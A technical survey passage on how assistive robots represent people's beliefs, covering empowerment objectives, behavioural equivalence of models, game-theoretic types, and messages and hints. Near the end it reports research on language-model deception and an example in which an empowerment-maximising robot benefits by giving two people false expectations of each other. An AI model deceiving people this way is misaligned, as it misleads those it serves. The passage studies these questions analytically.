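To measure power, the robot raises its estimate for each goal to a power ζ greater than 1, adds up the results and takes the logarithm to base 2. With ζ = 2, being certain of either of two outcomes gives log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. The person's reliability matters here too. If each option on a menu attains a different goal, the robot offers about

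(exp(β) − 1) / (ζ − 1)

options, because with more options the person would choose wrongly too often. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 options. With that many, the modelled person picks the one they want only 53% of the time, so this limit still leaves plenty of room for mistakes.

### Commitments in place of beliefs about the robot

The model stores what the robot has committed to doing, rather than what the person thinks it will do. A commitment removes actions from Aᵣ(s), so the minimum in equation 1 runs over fewer possibilities and can only stay the same or rise. States with different commitments count as different, even if they are physically identical.

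Heitzig and Potham illustrate this with a robot that can do task A or task B for a person who wants one of them. The robot can do a task immediately, commit to doing A if the person presses button 1 and B if they press button 2, or wait for a button press without committing to anything. In a slightly simplified version, the person has to press one of the buttons, acts without habits and does not discount. The table uses β = 3 and ζ = 2.

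| What the robot does | Person's Q-values for the right and wrong buttons | Chance of pressing the right button | Chance of getting A if they want A, and B if they want B | Sum of squared chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does A immediately | – | – | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Commits to a response for each button | 1 and 0 | 0.953 | 0.953 and 0.953 | 1.81 |
| Plans the same responses without committing | 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |

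If the robot has not committed, it could respond to either button by doing the wrong task, so both buttons have a Q-value of 0 and the person chooses at random. The robot's secret plan does not affect this choice. The robot therefore commits if the person is reliable enough to benefit. The sum exceeds 1 when the person presses the right button more than about 71% of the time, which requires β above 0.88.

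Heitzig and Potham point out that averaging over the robot's possible actions, instead of taking the worst, would give the same predictions here, since both buttons would then have a Q-value of 0.5. The two rules give different predictions when the person could succeed without the robot. Suppose someone who tries to move a heavy table alone has a 30% chance of success. They could instead take one end and wait, which succeeds if the robot helps and fails otherwise. With β = 5, the probability that they try alone is 0.82 under the worst-case rule and 0.27 under averaging. If the robot has committed to helping, the probability is 0.03 under either rule.

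A person whom the robot has already helped a hundred times would probably wait for its help. The equations still give a probability of 0.82 that the person tries alone, unless the designer writes the person's trust into the habitual policy. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the worst case to encourage the robot to make commitments, not for realism. The model also assumes that the person knows about every commitment, understands it and trusts the robot to keep it.

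An experiment tested the overall objective in a small grid where a locked door stood between a person and the goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without being told the goal. The grid contained only one simulated person, so the experiment did not test expectations about other people.

### Hidden facts bring memory and beliefs back

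These equations assume that the person sees the whole state. For situations where they do not, Heitzig and Potham replace the state in the person's Q-value with a memory m, which is the list of everything the person has observed:

Q(m, g, aₕ) = Σ b(s | m) · Σ μ(a₋ₕ | s, g) · min Σ T(s, a, s′) · [U(s′, g) + γ · Σ Oₕ(s′, a, oₕ) · V(m + oₕ, g)]

Here b(s | m) is the belief state that Bayes' rule produces from the memory, and m + oₕ is the memory with the latest observation added. The model therefore represents the person's beliefs explicitly. Unlike in Zhu and colleagues' model, the memory is perfect, so the person never forgets an observation, though they can still lack information.

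Because commitments are part of the state, the person can also be unsure about them. In the button example, suppose someone who wants A thinks there is a 50% chance that the robot has committed to the two responses and a 50% chance that it has committed to nothing. Button 1's Q-value is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and button 2's is still 0. With β = 3, the chance of pressing the right button falls from 0.953 to 0.82, so a commitment helps less if the person may not have heard it.

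The robot predicts the person's action by averaging their policy over the memories they could have in a given state. This can discard something the robot knows. Suppose that in half of the histories that end with the mug in the right-hand cupboard, Anna watched somebody put it there, and in the other half she was out of the room and still believes with probability 0.8 that it is in the left-hand cupboard. Her chance of opening the left-hand cupboard is about 0.007 in the first case and 0.953 in the second, which average to 0.48. A robot that saw her leave the room should predict 0.953, but these equations give 0.48 unless the state also records where she was. An interactive POMDP avoids this loss by tracking each state together with the person's belief. Heitzig and Potham present their version as one of several possible generalisations and did not test it.

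### What changed in the 2026 version

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) keeps the aim of increasing people's power but no longer derives the person's behaviour from equations 1 to 3. Instead, the planner receives a ready-made policy for each goal. The paper drops the worst-case rule, and the expectations μ appear only in an appendix, as part of an example of how a designer might construct such a policy.

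In the new version, people can adapt to the robot's past behaviour, because the state can record it. They do not respond directly to the robot's policy, which they cannot observe. In the table example, the supplied policy could have someone wait for the robot with probability 0.9 once it has helped them three times. This is more realistic than permanent distrust, but the designer has to get the 0.9 from data or from a separate model of how trust develops.

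The argument for commitments again involves beliefs about the robot. The 2025 paper used the worst-case rule to prove that, with one perfectly rational person, a robot does at least as well by committing at the start to the policy it would have followed anyway. The 2026 proof instead assumes that the person has beliefs about what the robot will do, which give some probability to every action the robot has not ruled out. If the robot commits to a single course of action, only that one remains, so the person's belief about it must be correct.

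The benefit of a commitment now depends on what the person already expects. Suppose that, without any commitment, someone believes with probability 0.9 that button 1 leads to A and button 2 to B, and the robot does plan this. With β = 3, they press the right button with probability 0.92, and the sum of squared chances is 1.68. A commitment raises the sum only to 1.81, whereas under the worst-case rule it would have risen from 0.5. According to both papers, the robot may sometimes gain by leaving people with false expectations about each other.

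The 2026 paper does not extend its method to partial observation. The supplied policy takes the real state as input, as the policy in CLIPS does, so a designer has to include a person's memory in the state to represent that person's false beliefs.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest a middle ground between their approach and assistance games. The robot would start with no assumptions about people's goals, update the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule as it watched them, and give more weight to the more likely goals when measuring power. By adjusting how quickly the robot learns and forgets, a designer could choose how far it specialises in the goals people seem to have and how far it keeps other options open for them.

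## When the two representations predict the same behaviour

A robot that helps Anna find a mug gets its reward from what she does. If two beliefs would lead her to do the same things, the robot can treat them as one without losing any reward, and it can store the behaviour instead of the beliefs. *Minimal Mental Models* (Pynadath and Marsella, 2007) makes the general argument that once a planner knows how another agent will behave, the reasoning behind that behaviour usually makes no difference to the planner's decision.

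The argument fails when the planner's objective depends on the belief itself. Pynadath and Marsella mention a teacher who would rather have her pupils like her than fear her, even if they would obey her either way. Sreedharan and colleagues' port robot, which has to leave its supervisor with a particular belief, is another example. Planners like these have to represent beliefs whether or not the beliefs affect anyone's actions.

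### Behavioural equivalence

Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, define when a planner can merge two models, and credit the idea to a 2006 paper by Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz. The solution of a model m, written OPT(m), is a *policy tree*. The agent's first action is at the root. From there, one branch for each thing the agent might observe leads to its next action, and so on for T steps. Two models are *behaviourally equivalent* if they have the same tree:

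OPT(m) = OPT(m′)

For a person who chooses partly at random, the matching condition is

P(a | h, m) = P(a | h, m′) for every action a and every history h of up to T steps.

The person must also be equally likely to make each observation under both models. Someone who hears well and someone who hears badly could follow the same tree but end up on different branches. Zeng and Doshi avoid this problem by assuming the models differ only in the agent's beliefs.

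The planner keeps one representative m̂ of each group of equivalent models and gives it the probability of the whole group:

b̂(m̂ | s) = Σ b(m | s)

The planner takes the sum over the models in the group separately for each physical state s, because what Anna believes about the mug may be related to where it is.

Zeng and Doshi prove that merging equivalent models leaves the planner's best policy unchanged. With one step left, a model affects the expected reward of each of the planner's actions only through the action it predicts, so adding up the probabilities of models that predict the same action doesn't change that reward. With more steps left, equivalent models that receive the same observation follow the same branch of the same policy tree, so they are still equivalent at the next step and the argument applies again.

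An indirect representation can therefore predict exactly the same behaviour as an explicit belief model if it stores one history-dependent policy for each group. The planner still has to track where the person is in the policy tree, because it may not know what they have observed. That position works as a memory, like the nodes in You and colleagues' controllers.

### Why many beliefs share one policy

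Suppose Anna has a third option, which is to ask the robot where the mug is. Asking costs 1 and always gets her the mug. If p is her probability that the mug is in the left-hand cupboard, then

Q(left) = 10p, Q(right) = 10(1 − p) and Q(ask) = 10 − 1 = 9.

A perfectly rational Anna asks whenever p lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Infinitely many beliefs fall in this range, but they all produce the same action. To predict her choice, the robot needs only three policies: open the right-hand cupboard, ask, or open the left-hand one.

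Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that the tiger game has the same thresholds when one step is left. If b is the player's probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 10b − 100(1 − b). This is better than listening, which is worth −1, only when b is above 0.9.

Different beliefs usually lead to exactly the same policy only if the person is perfectly rational. Under a Boltzmann policy with β = 0.5, Anna asks 78% of the time if p = 0.55 and 55% of the time if p = 0.85. Almost any change in her belief slightly changes how often she asks, so a planner that uses Boltzmann policies can usually merge beliefs only approximately. It can still exactly merge people with identical Q-values, such as Anna and Ben in their original choice between two cupboards.

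Suppose Anna is perfectly rational and, just before she asks, notices that the left-hand cupboard is ajar. She thinks this is four times as likely if the mug is in there as if it isn't, so by Bayes' rule she multiplies her odds that the mug is there by four.

| Belief before the hint | Action without the hint | Belief after the hint | Action after the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | asks | 0.83 | asks |
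| 0.85 | asks | 0.96 | opens the left-hand cupboard |

If the designer did not foresee the hint, the robot merges the two beliefs and predicts a question in both cases. A model that included the hint would have a branch for it in the policy tree, and beliefs between about 0.69 and 0.9 would form a separate group. Two beliefs are therefore equivalent only for the observations that the model includes.

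### How merging slows the growth in models

In an interactive POMDP, every candidate model of the other agent can split into several at each step, because the planner does not know what the agent did or observed. After t steps there could be as many as

|M₀| · (|A| · |Ω|)ᵗ

models, where M₀ is the initial set, A the agent's actions and Ω its possible observations. In the tiger game, a player who ignores the other has three actions and can hear two different growls, so 50 models could become 50 × 6³ = 10,800 after three steps.

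Zeng and Doshi avoid creating most of these models. Their program first solves the initial models and combines the policy trees into a graph in which identical subtrees share a node. Before it updates a model, it looks up the node that would come next. If another model has already reached that node, the program skips the update and adds the probability to the existing model.

In one of their examples, three possible players believe the tiger is on the left with probability 0.01, 0.05 or 0.5. All three listen first, and the two possible growls would turn these three models into six, but merging models that predict the same behaviour leaves only three. The players who start at 0.01 and 0.05 follow the same tree, and a player who starts at 0.5 and hears a growl from the right then behaves like one who started at 0.01 and heard a growl from the left.

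The table shows how long planning took for the tiger game. The last two columns give times for approximate methods, which Zeng and Doshi adjusted so that the plans were of similar quality.

| Levels of nesting | Steps | No merging | Exact merging | Also merging nearby beliefs | Merging by next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5.8 s | 0.47 s | 0.13 s | 0.42 s |
| 1 | 8 | out of memory | 10.5 s | 1.3 s | 1.6 s |
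| 1 | 14 | out of memory | 2 h 4 min | 15 min 6 s | 15 min 15 s |
| 2 | 3 | 3 min 24 s | 11 s | 4.6 s | 3.1 s |
| 2 | 6 | out of memory | 22 min 6 s | 6 min 54 s | 3 min 3 s |
| 2 | 10 | out of memory | 2 h 48 min | 27 min 36 s | 16 min 54 s |

Where both exact methods finished, merging made planning 12 to 19 times faster without changing the plan. The savings depend on how many distinct behaviours the task allows. In another test, a drone chased a fugitive trying to reach a safe house on a nine-cell grid. The 30 models of the fugitive fell into 16 groups, so merging removed only about half of them. Zeng and Doshi also noticed that groups of equivalent beliefs shrink as the number of steps increases. A longer task gives people more chances to observe something that leads them to act differently.

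### Merging models that make no difference to the planner

Pynadath and Marsella go further and merge models that predict different behaviour if the difference does not affect the planner. They measure how much the planner would lose by planning for m′ when the true model is m:

loss = EU(plan for m | m) − EU(plan for m′ | m)

EU(plan | m) is the planner's expected reward from a plan when m is true. If the loss is zero or less, the models are *utility equivalent* and the planner can drop m. A designer who wants a smaller set of models can allow losses up to a threshold θ.

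One test used a simulated classroom, where the planner was a bully deciding whether to pick on a victim while another pupil looked on. The bully had to predict whom the teacher would scold or punish. The teacher's behaviour depended on how much weight she gave to the interests of the bully, the onlooker and the victim. The weights added up to 1 and varied in steps of 0.1, which gave 66 models of the teacher. She had seven possible responses to each of four combinations of pupils' behaviour, so there were 7⁴ = 2,401 possible policies.

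Pynadath and Marsella repeated the test for 66 kinds of bully, who differed in how much they valued their own power, the onlooker's approval and the victim's suffering. Merging models of the teacher with equivalent behaviour left each bully with four or five. Across all 4,356 pairings, the teacher used only eight of her 2,401 policies. Merging by utility reduced the models further, to between two and four. For example, a bully who cared only about hurting the victim did not need to predict his own punishment, but he still had to predict the onlooker's, because fear of it might stop the onlooker from laughing at the victim.

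The effect of a loss threshold varied widely between kinds of bully. Seven kinds needed only one model if they accepted a loss of up to 10%, so they did not need to distinguish between teachers. One kind still needed four models even when it accepted a loss of up to 25%.

These models differed in what the teacher wanted, so the method can merge models with different aims as well as models with different beliefs. The resulting set of models suits one planner with one task. If the bully began to care about his own punishment, he would need distinctions between models that he had discarded. Chandrasekaran (2010) also takes the planner's point of view in *Approximate Model Equivalence for Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, and merges models that imply the same probabilities for the planner's own future actions and observations.

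### Approximate equivalence and its errors

A planner has to solve the models before it can compare their policy trees, and solving them can take most of the computing time. Zeng and Doshi reduce this work by solving only a random selection of models, plus any model whose belief is more than ε from every belief in the selection. They give each remaining model the policy tree of the solved model with the nearest belief. The distance is again the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities.

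To bound the error, let α list the expected total reward of the correct tree from each physical state, and let α′ do the same for the borrowed tree. An agent with belief b expects α·b from the correct tree and α′·b from the borrowed one. The borrowed tree is the best one for the neighbour's belief b′, so

α·b − α′·b ≤ |(α − α′)·(b − b′)| ≤ (R_max − R_min) · T · ε,

where R_max and R_min are the agent's largest and smallest possible rewards in one step. In the tiger game, rewards range from −100 to 10, so with three steps and ε = 0.01 the bound is 110 × 3 × 0.01 = 3.3. If the planner may also assign models to the wrong group at later steps, the bound grows by another factor of T, to 9.9. With ten steps and ε = 0.1, the larger bound is 1,100, which is the biggest possible difference between any two total rewards over ten steps and so guarantees nothing. In ten-step tests, the approximate plans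 still approached the exact ones as ε became smaller.

The bound limits how much the *other agent* would lose by following the wrong tree. As with You and colleagues' controllers, the planner can still mispredict what that agent does. For instance, a robot that has merged Anna's belief of 0.901 with one of 0.899 will wait for a question she doesn't ask. Zeng and Doshi say the effect on the planner's own reward is hard to determine. They also could not find a useful bound for planners that solve more deeply nested models approximately.

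Another approximation compares only the first few levels of each tree. In *Improved Use of Partial Policies for Identifying Behavioral Equivalence*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2012) merge two models if their trees match to a certain depth and the beliefs at the end of each path are close enough. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as the distributions become more different. The method works best when the world changes at random, because differences in belief then matter less over time. For example, if the divergence starts at 0.64 and halves at every step, it falls to 0.01 after six steps, so the program does not need to compare longer paths.

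In the tiger game, the tiger stays put while both players listen, so this reasoning gives no depth at which to stop, and the designer has to choose one. A newer version of the method stops following a path as soon as the beliefs along it are close enough. It planned an eight-step game in 0.21 seconds, while comparing whole trees took 1.3 seconds. It planned a 20-step game in 2.5 seconds.

The most drastic approximation is to merge all models that predict the same *next* action. This leaves at most one group per action, so at most three in the tiger game. But models in the same group may predict different later actions, and the planner loses track of which later actions follow which earlier ones. In Zeng and Doshi's example, the merged models allow the other player to open the right-hand door, listen once and then open a door again, a sequence that none of the original models predicts. In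 the drone task with six steps, this approximation earned only about 60% as much as merging nearby beliefs. With eight steps on the small grid, however, it took 24 minutes instead of more than three hours.

### Types and belief hierarchies in game theory

Game theorists faced the same choice of representation in the 1960s. In many games, players do not know each other's preferences or information, so they can have beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on without end. In 1967, John Harsanyi proposed replacing these nested beliefs with a *type* for each player, which represents everything the player knows privately and determines how they behave. A single probability distribution describes how likely each combination of types is.

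An invented example shows how types can replace nested beliefs. Suppose Anna either saw where the mug went or did not, and the robot either knows where it is or does not. Both know these probabilities:

| | Robot knows | Robot does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Anna saw the mug | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Anna did not see it | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If Anna saw the mug, she believes with probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 that the robot knows where it is. If the robot knows where the mug is, it believes with probability 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67 that Anna saw it. So if Anna saw the mug, she believes with probability 0.8 that the robot believes with probability of about 0.67 that she did. The calculation can continue to any depth, so the four numbers determine the whole hierarchy of beliefs and none of it needs to be stored.

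This depends on both players knowing the table. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) reports that Harsanyi's idea was controversial at first because it assumed that players know the true distribution of types from the start. Later theorists, including Mertens and Zamir (1985) and Brandenburger and Dekel (1993), started from the hierarchies and treated each complete hierarchy as a type. The intentional models in an interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also call types, follow this explicit approach but stop at a finite level.

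Behavioural equivalence has a counterpart in the work of Dekel and colleagues, who, according to Zeng and Doshi, regard two types as close if they behave similarly in every strategic situation. This is a much stricter test than comparing behaviour in one task. Anna's beliefs of 0.55 and 0.85 lead to the same behaviour in a kitchen with no hints, but not when she can ask at a cost of 2, because a person with p = 0.85 would then open the left-hand cupboard.

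### Learning which type a person is

Albrecht and colleagues treat a type as a program that takes the history of the interaction and returns a probability for each action. This is the most general form of indirect representation. The program may contain a belief and update it, but the planner receives only the resulting probabilities. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) presents this as a less demanding alternative to interactive POMDPs. The method assumes that every player can see the full state and everyone's actions.

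As when inferring a goal, the planner multiplies each type's probability by the probability of each observed action under that type. A few observations can be enough to favour one type strongly. Suppose one type opens the left-hand cupboard with probability 0.953 and another with probability 0.5, and the two types start out equally likely. After the person has opened the left-hand cupboard four times, the first type has probability 0.93.

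Albrecht and Ramamoorthy prove that the planner's predictions become correct under three conditions: the person keeps the same type throughout, that type is in the planner's set, and the planner gives every type in the set a positive initial probability. For any ε > 0, however small, there is then a time after which

(1 − ε) · P_planner ≤ P_true ≤ (1 + ε) · P_planner

for every future course of events that can really happen. P_planner is the probability the planner gives to that course of events, and P_true is its real probability. The proof extends a 1993 result by the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer. Someone who learns still counts as having a fixed type, provided the type's program describes how they learn.

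A planner can predict a person's behaviour correctly without identifying the right type. If Anna and Ben are the only candidates and are always equally likely to open the left-hand cupboard, the planner's predictions are correct, but its odds between the two never change as it watches.

The guarantee also covers only events that can happen given how the planner behaves. A robot that wrongly expects Anna to ignore questions may never ask her any, and so never find out that it is wrong. Initial probabilities can have lasting effects in this way. Albrecht and colleagues found in experiments that they can significantly change a planner's long-term reward, and that the size of the effect depended on how far ahead the planner looked.

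If people switch between types, multiplying probabilities can fail completely. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy describe a player who is equally likely at each turn to be a type that always chooses A or a type that always chooses B. Once the player has chosen both actions, each type has given zero probability to an action the player took, so both types have probability zero and the planner can predict nothing. With Boltzmann policies, the probabilities would not reach zero but would keep shifting back and forth between the two types.

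Adding each type's action probabilities, instead of multiplying them, solves this problem and gives both types a probability of one half. But it can fail when the type is fixed. Suppose a player always chooses A, and the planner considers one type that always chooses A and another that does so half the time. After t turns the sums are t and t/2, so the planner's probabilities stay at two thirds and one third. Multiplying would bring them steadily closer to 1 and 0. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy prove that adding finds the right distribution if, in the long run, the types act without randomness and never choose the same action. Boltzmann policies break both conditions because they give every action some probability.

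Another difficulty arises when the person is also learning about the planner. Albrecht and colleagues cite work by Nachbar and by Foster and Young showing that, in certain games, players who learn about each other cannot all predict correctly and also act optimally on their predictions.

In practice, the person's true type is often missing from the set. Albrecht and Stone describe experiments by Barrett and colleagues in a pursuit game, where a planner could still perform well if its set contained a type similar enough to the true one. To detect a bad match, Albrecht and colleagues developed a statistical test that checks during the interaction whether the assumed type could plausibly have produced the observed actions.

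Designers can also try to make the set more varied before the interaction starts. *Diversifying Agent's Behaviors in Interactive Decision Models* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) breaks known policy trees into sequences of actions and observations, uses representative sequences to generate new trees, and keeps a selection of trees that differ from one another as much as possible. The resulting set is more likely to contain the true behaviour. However, the new trees still branch only on observations in the designer's model, so none of them describes what Anna would do after a hint that the designer left out.

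## What is lost when the person can learn something new

A list of Q-values has no branches, even for observations the designer foresaw. This matters once the robot can tell people things. In the kitchen, Anna believes with probability 0.8 that the mug is in the left-hand cupboard, though it is in the right-hand one. Ben knows that his bowl is in the left-hand cupboard. Each opens the left-hand cupboard first with probability 0.953. Suppose the robot thinks the person coming in is equally likely to be Anna or Ben, and it can say where the mug is for a penalty of 1.

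### What the message is worth

If Anna believes the robot, her Q-values become 0 for left and 10 for right, and with β = 0.5 she almost always opens the right-hand cupboard. The message contains no information about Ben's bowl, so he acts as he would have without it.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of opening the left-hand cupboard if the robot is silent | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| The same chance if the robot speaks | 0.007 | 0.953 |
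| Average reward if the robot is silent | 0.47 | 7.72 |
| Average reward if the robot speaks | 9.93 | 7.72 |

Speaking is worth about 9.46 if the person is Anna and nothing if it is Ben. That averages 4.73, or 3.73 after the cost of the message. In general,

value of speaking = Σ P(m) · [W(m after the message) − W(m)] − cost,

where the sum runs over the planner's models of the person, and W is the reward a person with model m would really get, given where things are.

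A planner that stores only Anna and Ben's shared Q-values has no rule for changing them after a remark about a mug. It predicts 0.953 whether or not it speaks, so the message seems to carry a penalty of 1 and achieve nothing, and the robot stays silent. An assistant like CLIPS would also stay silent, because its model of the person takes the real state as input and so predicts that Anna will go to the right-hand cupboard without help.

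With an explicit belief model, the robot can also work out when the message isn't worth sending. If Anna already thought with probability 0.8 that the mug was on the right, telling her would add only about 0.41 to her reward. If she has the false belief, the robot should speak whenever the probability that the person is Anna is above about 0.11.

### Storing a response to every message

The stored policies were too simple, but the indirect representation can use history-dependent policies that depend on what the robot says. Under one such policy, Anna would open the left-hand cupboard with probability 0.953 after silence and 0.007 after the message, and under another, with probability 0.953 in both cases. A planner with these two policies also calculates that speaking is worth 3.73, without a variable for what Anna believes. This works as long as the policies cover every message the robot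 might send.

If the robot can say any of ten things or nothing at each step, there are 11⁵ = 161,051 possible sequences over five steps, and a policy needs an entry for Anna's response to each. Many of the responses will be the same, but the designer has to find out which. An explicit model of Anna's beliefs can store her probability for each possible location of the mug and update it with Bayes' rule after any of these sequences.

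The designer also needs a way to obtain the responses. Computing them from a model of Anna's beliefs requires building the explicit model, even if the finished planner no longer contains it. The alternative is to learn the responses from recordings of people who received such messages. Recordings of people who received no messages would not help, because Anna and Ben behave identically without them.

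The stored responses fail when something happens that they do not cover. Suppose Anna last saw the mug on the left, and the robot says, "I moved the mug this morning." She would now look on the right, but a table with an entry only for "the mug is on the right" gives no prediction. Or suppose someone replaces the cupboard doors with glass ones. Anna can now see the mug, but a policy that branches only on spoken messages still assigns probability 0.953 to her opening the left-hand cupboard. With an explicit model, the designer changes the observation function so that people can see through the doors, and the existing update rule produces the new prediction.

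The explicit model also needs assumptions, particularly about trust. If Anna thinks the robot is right only 90% of the time, the message lowers her probability for the left-hand cupboard from 0.8 to 0.31, and she still opens it first about 13% of the time. Speaking to her is then worth 8.25 instead of 9.46. If the designer gets her trust badly wrong, the model will mispredict her response to every message.

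A model learned from data might also contain variables labelled as beliefs that have little influence on its predictions. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) describes a test for this, using a model of how people make high-stakes decisions, such as how to respond to a disaster. The researchers held the observations fixed and changed the belief variables just before the model predicted an action. Reversing confident beliefs, those below 0.2 or above 0.8, greatly changed the predictions, while pushing beliefs near 0.5 to 0 or 1 had very little effect. This shows that the variables influence the model's predictions, but not that a real person's actions would change in the same way after a message.

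### Actions that tell people something

A robot can also inform people without speaking. Nakahashi and Yamada (2021), in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent*, studied this in a game where a person and a computer agent chase two objects through a maze. They have to approach an object from both sides to catch it, and neither player can turn back. One object is a better target, but it is hard for a person to see which. In some mazes, for example, the nearer object can escape through a side passage.

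Nakahashi and Yamada built three agents, which differed in what they assumed about the person's target:

- The *supportive* agent assumes that the person's target never changes. It infers the target from the person's moves and helps with it.
- The *explicit guidance* agent shows the person the best target and assumes they will go for it.
- The *implicit guidance* agent assumes that the person watches how it moves, infers which object it is after, and may switch to that object.

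The implicit guidance agent predicts the person's new target with Bayes' rule:

P(target | agent's move) ∝ P(target) · P(agent's move | target)

The last factor is a Boltzmann policy, so the modelled person assumes that the agent usually makes good moves for its target.

The agent can start along a central path, which is the shortest way to either object, or take a detour that suits only one of them. Suppose an agent that wants the upper object takes the upper detour with probability 0.2, and one that wants the lower object does so with probability 0.01. A person who starts with even odds and sees the agent take this detour will conclude with probability 0.95 that it wants the upper object. If catching that object is worth 100 points, the other cannot be caught and the detour loses 2 points, then raising the chance that the person goes for the right object from 0.5 to 0.95 gains about 43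 points overall. The supportive agent cannot find this plan because the person's target is fixed in its model, so a detour only wastes time.

Nakahashi and Yamada recruited 100 adults in Japan through a crowdsourcing site and excluded three who failed simple check tasks. Each participant played five mazes with each agent, in random order. Nobody told them that the agent's movements might guide them. Participants caught the best object significantly more often with either guidance agent than with the supportive one, and the two guidance agents did not differ significantly.

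Participants also rated the agents on a seven-point scale. They felt they had more initiative with the implicit guidance agent than with the explicit one, which they found harder to work with. Nakahashi and Yamada suggest that the extra information on the screen may explain that difficulty. Ratings of how easily people could find the agent's target did not differ significantly among the three agents, so people may have followed the hints without recognising them as the agent's intention.

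The hints were easy to read because the mazes had only two objects and a few clearly different paths. The agent had no variable for the person's beliefs about the maze. It tracked only their target, but it had a rule for how its own actions would change that target, and this rule was enough to make it take the detour.

A hint works only if the person interprets it as the planner predicts. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) argues that a robot trying to make its goal clear therefore needs a model of how the observer interprets its actions, and that if this model is too inaccurate, the observer may find the plan unclear.

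The person may also think of an explanation that the planner left out. In *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) consider an office robot whose manager thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail. Some earlier methods would have the robot take a very roundabout route to show that it is delivering coffee, as long as the route makes even less sense for mail. Sreedharan and colleagues add a third hypothesis, that the robot is doing something the manager has not thought of, under which every route is equally likely.

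Suppose, with invented numbers, that the manager gives coffee and mail a probability of 0.475 each and the unknown explanation 0.05. The roundabout route has probability 0.001 under coffee, zero under mail and 0.02 under the unknown explanation. If coffee and mail were the only hypotheses, the manager would be certain that the robot was delivering coffee, but including the unknown explanation lowers the probability of coffee to 0.32, and the manager will probably think something has gone wrong.

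### When correcting a belief costs too much

In the kitchen, one sentence is enough to correct Anna's belief. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, describe a case in which persuading the person takes longer than doing things their way. A "centaur" here is a team in which a machine proposes each action and a person either allows it or overrides it. The modelled person overrides action a if

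V(b) − Q(b, a) > c,

where b is the person's belief state, V(b) is the value of what they think is the best action, and c is the effort of taking over. The machine can therefore be right about the world and still have its proposal rejected because of what the person believes.

In one example, a rover collects good rocks and avoids bad ones. It can test a rock from a distance, but less reliably the farther away the rock is. The machine's model correctly treats the sensor as reliable at long range, but the person thinks the sensor is very poor. The machine's preferred plan is to test every rock from the starting point and visit only the good ones. The person prefers to drive to each rock and test it there.

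Suppose a reading taken from a distance is right 95% of the time but the person thinks it is right only 55% of the time, and both the machine and the person start with even odds that a rock is good. After one "bad" reading, the machine's probability that the rock is good is 0.05 and the person's is 0.45. To bring the person's probability down to 0.1, the machine needs eleven more "bad" readings than "good" ones. If driving to the rock takes six steps and each reading takes one, driving there is quicker.

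Çelikok and colleagues also prove a limit on how far apart the two beliefs can be, on average, after one more observation. They write D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the machine's belief and the person's:

average D after ≤ (1 − α) · D + 3γ√ε − (γ · D / (√2 · log(1/μ)))²

α measures how much random change in the world reduces old differences in belief, and γ measures how informative the observations are, from 0 if they reveal nothing to 1 if they reveal everything. The error in the person's model of the sensor is at most ε, and μ is the smallest probability that either of them gives to any state. The rocks in the rover example do not change, so α is 0 and only more measurements, which take time, can bring the beliefs closer together.

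The bound is too loose to guarantee much. With α = 0, γ = 0.9, D = 0.5 and μ = 0.05, the last term subtracts only about 0.011, so the bound guarantees that the beliefs move closer only if ε is below about 0.00002. Çelikok and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and did not test the rover example.

A machine can also plan around a person's false belief without correcting it. In one of the simulations, a person collects food on a grid and keeps a shelter standing. Each move fails 10% of the time, but the person thinks that diagonal moves always fail and other moves fail 55% of the time. The machine inferred this belief from the person's overrides in about ten steps, then proposed diagonal moves when the person would allow them. The team did better than the person alone and better than a machine that ignored the person's beliefs. To do this, the machine needed an accurate model of the false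 belief.

### Honesty as a condition on beliefs

A designer may want the robot to avoid misleading people even when misleading them would produce better results. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), a study of deception by language models, adapts a definition from psychology and defines deception as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate information to create or maintain a belief that the deceiver considers false. A planner that represents people only by their policies cannot apply this definition because it has no record of what they believe.

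Checking that every statement is true would not be enough, because a true statement can strengthen a false belief. Suppose the robot truthfully tells Anna that there is a plate in the right-hand cupboard. If she thinks the robot would be four times as likely to say this when the mug is on the left, her probability for the left-hand cupboard, where she wrongly believes the mug to be, rises from 0.8 to 0.94. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes a measure called *belief misalignment* that would detect this. It compares what the listener believes after each statement with the true state of the world, for every feature the listener cares about.

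Heitzig and Potham show that a robot can have a reason to mislead people even when its objective is to empower them. In their example, two rational people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The robot cannot change the consequences of these choices, but it can choose what each person expects the other to do. A person who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating, which gives them a 1/3 chance of reaching their goal instead of 1/6. A person who expects the other to cooperate does better by defecting, which raises their chance from 3/4 to 1.

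The last column of the table gives the sum of 1/(chance)² for the two people, which the robot tries to keep low when ζ = 2. It leaves out a final exponent that does not affect the order.

| What the two people expect of each other | What they do | Their chances of success | Robot's quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect defection (false) | Both cooperate | 3/4 and 3/4 | 3.6 |
| The first expects defection, the second cooperation (true) | The first cooperates, the second defects | 1/3 and 1 | 10 |
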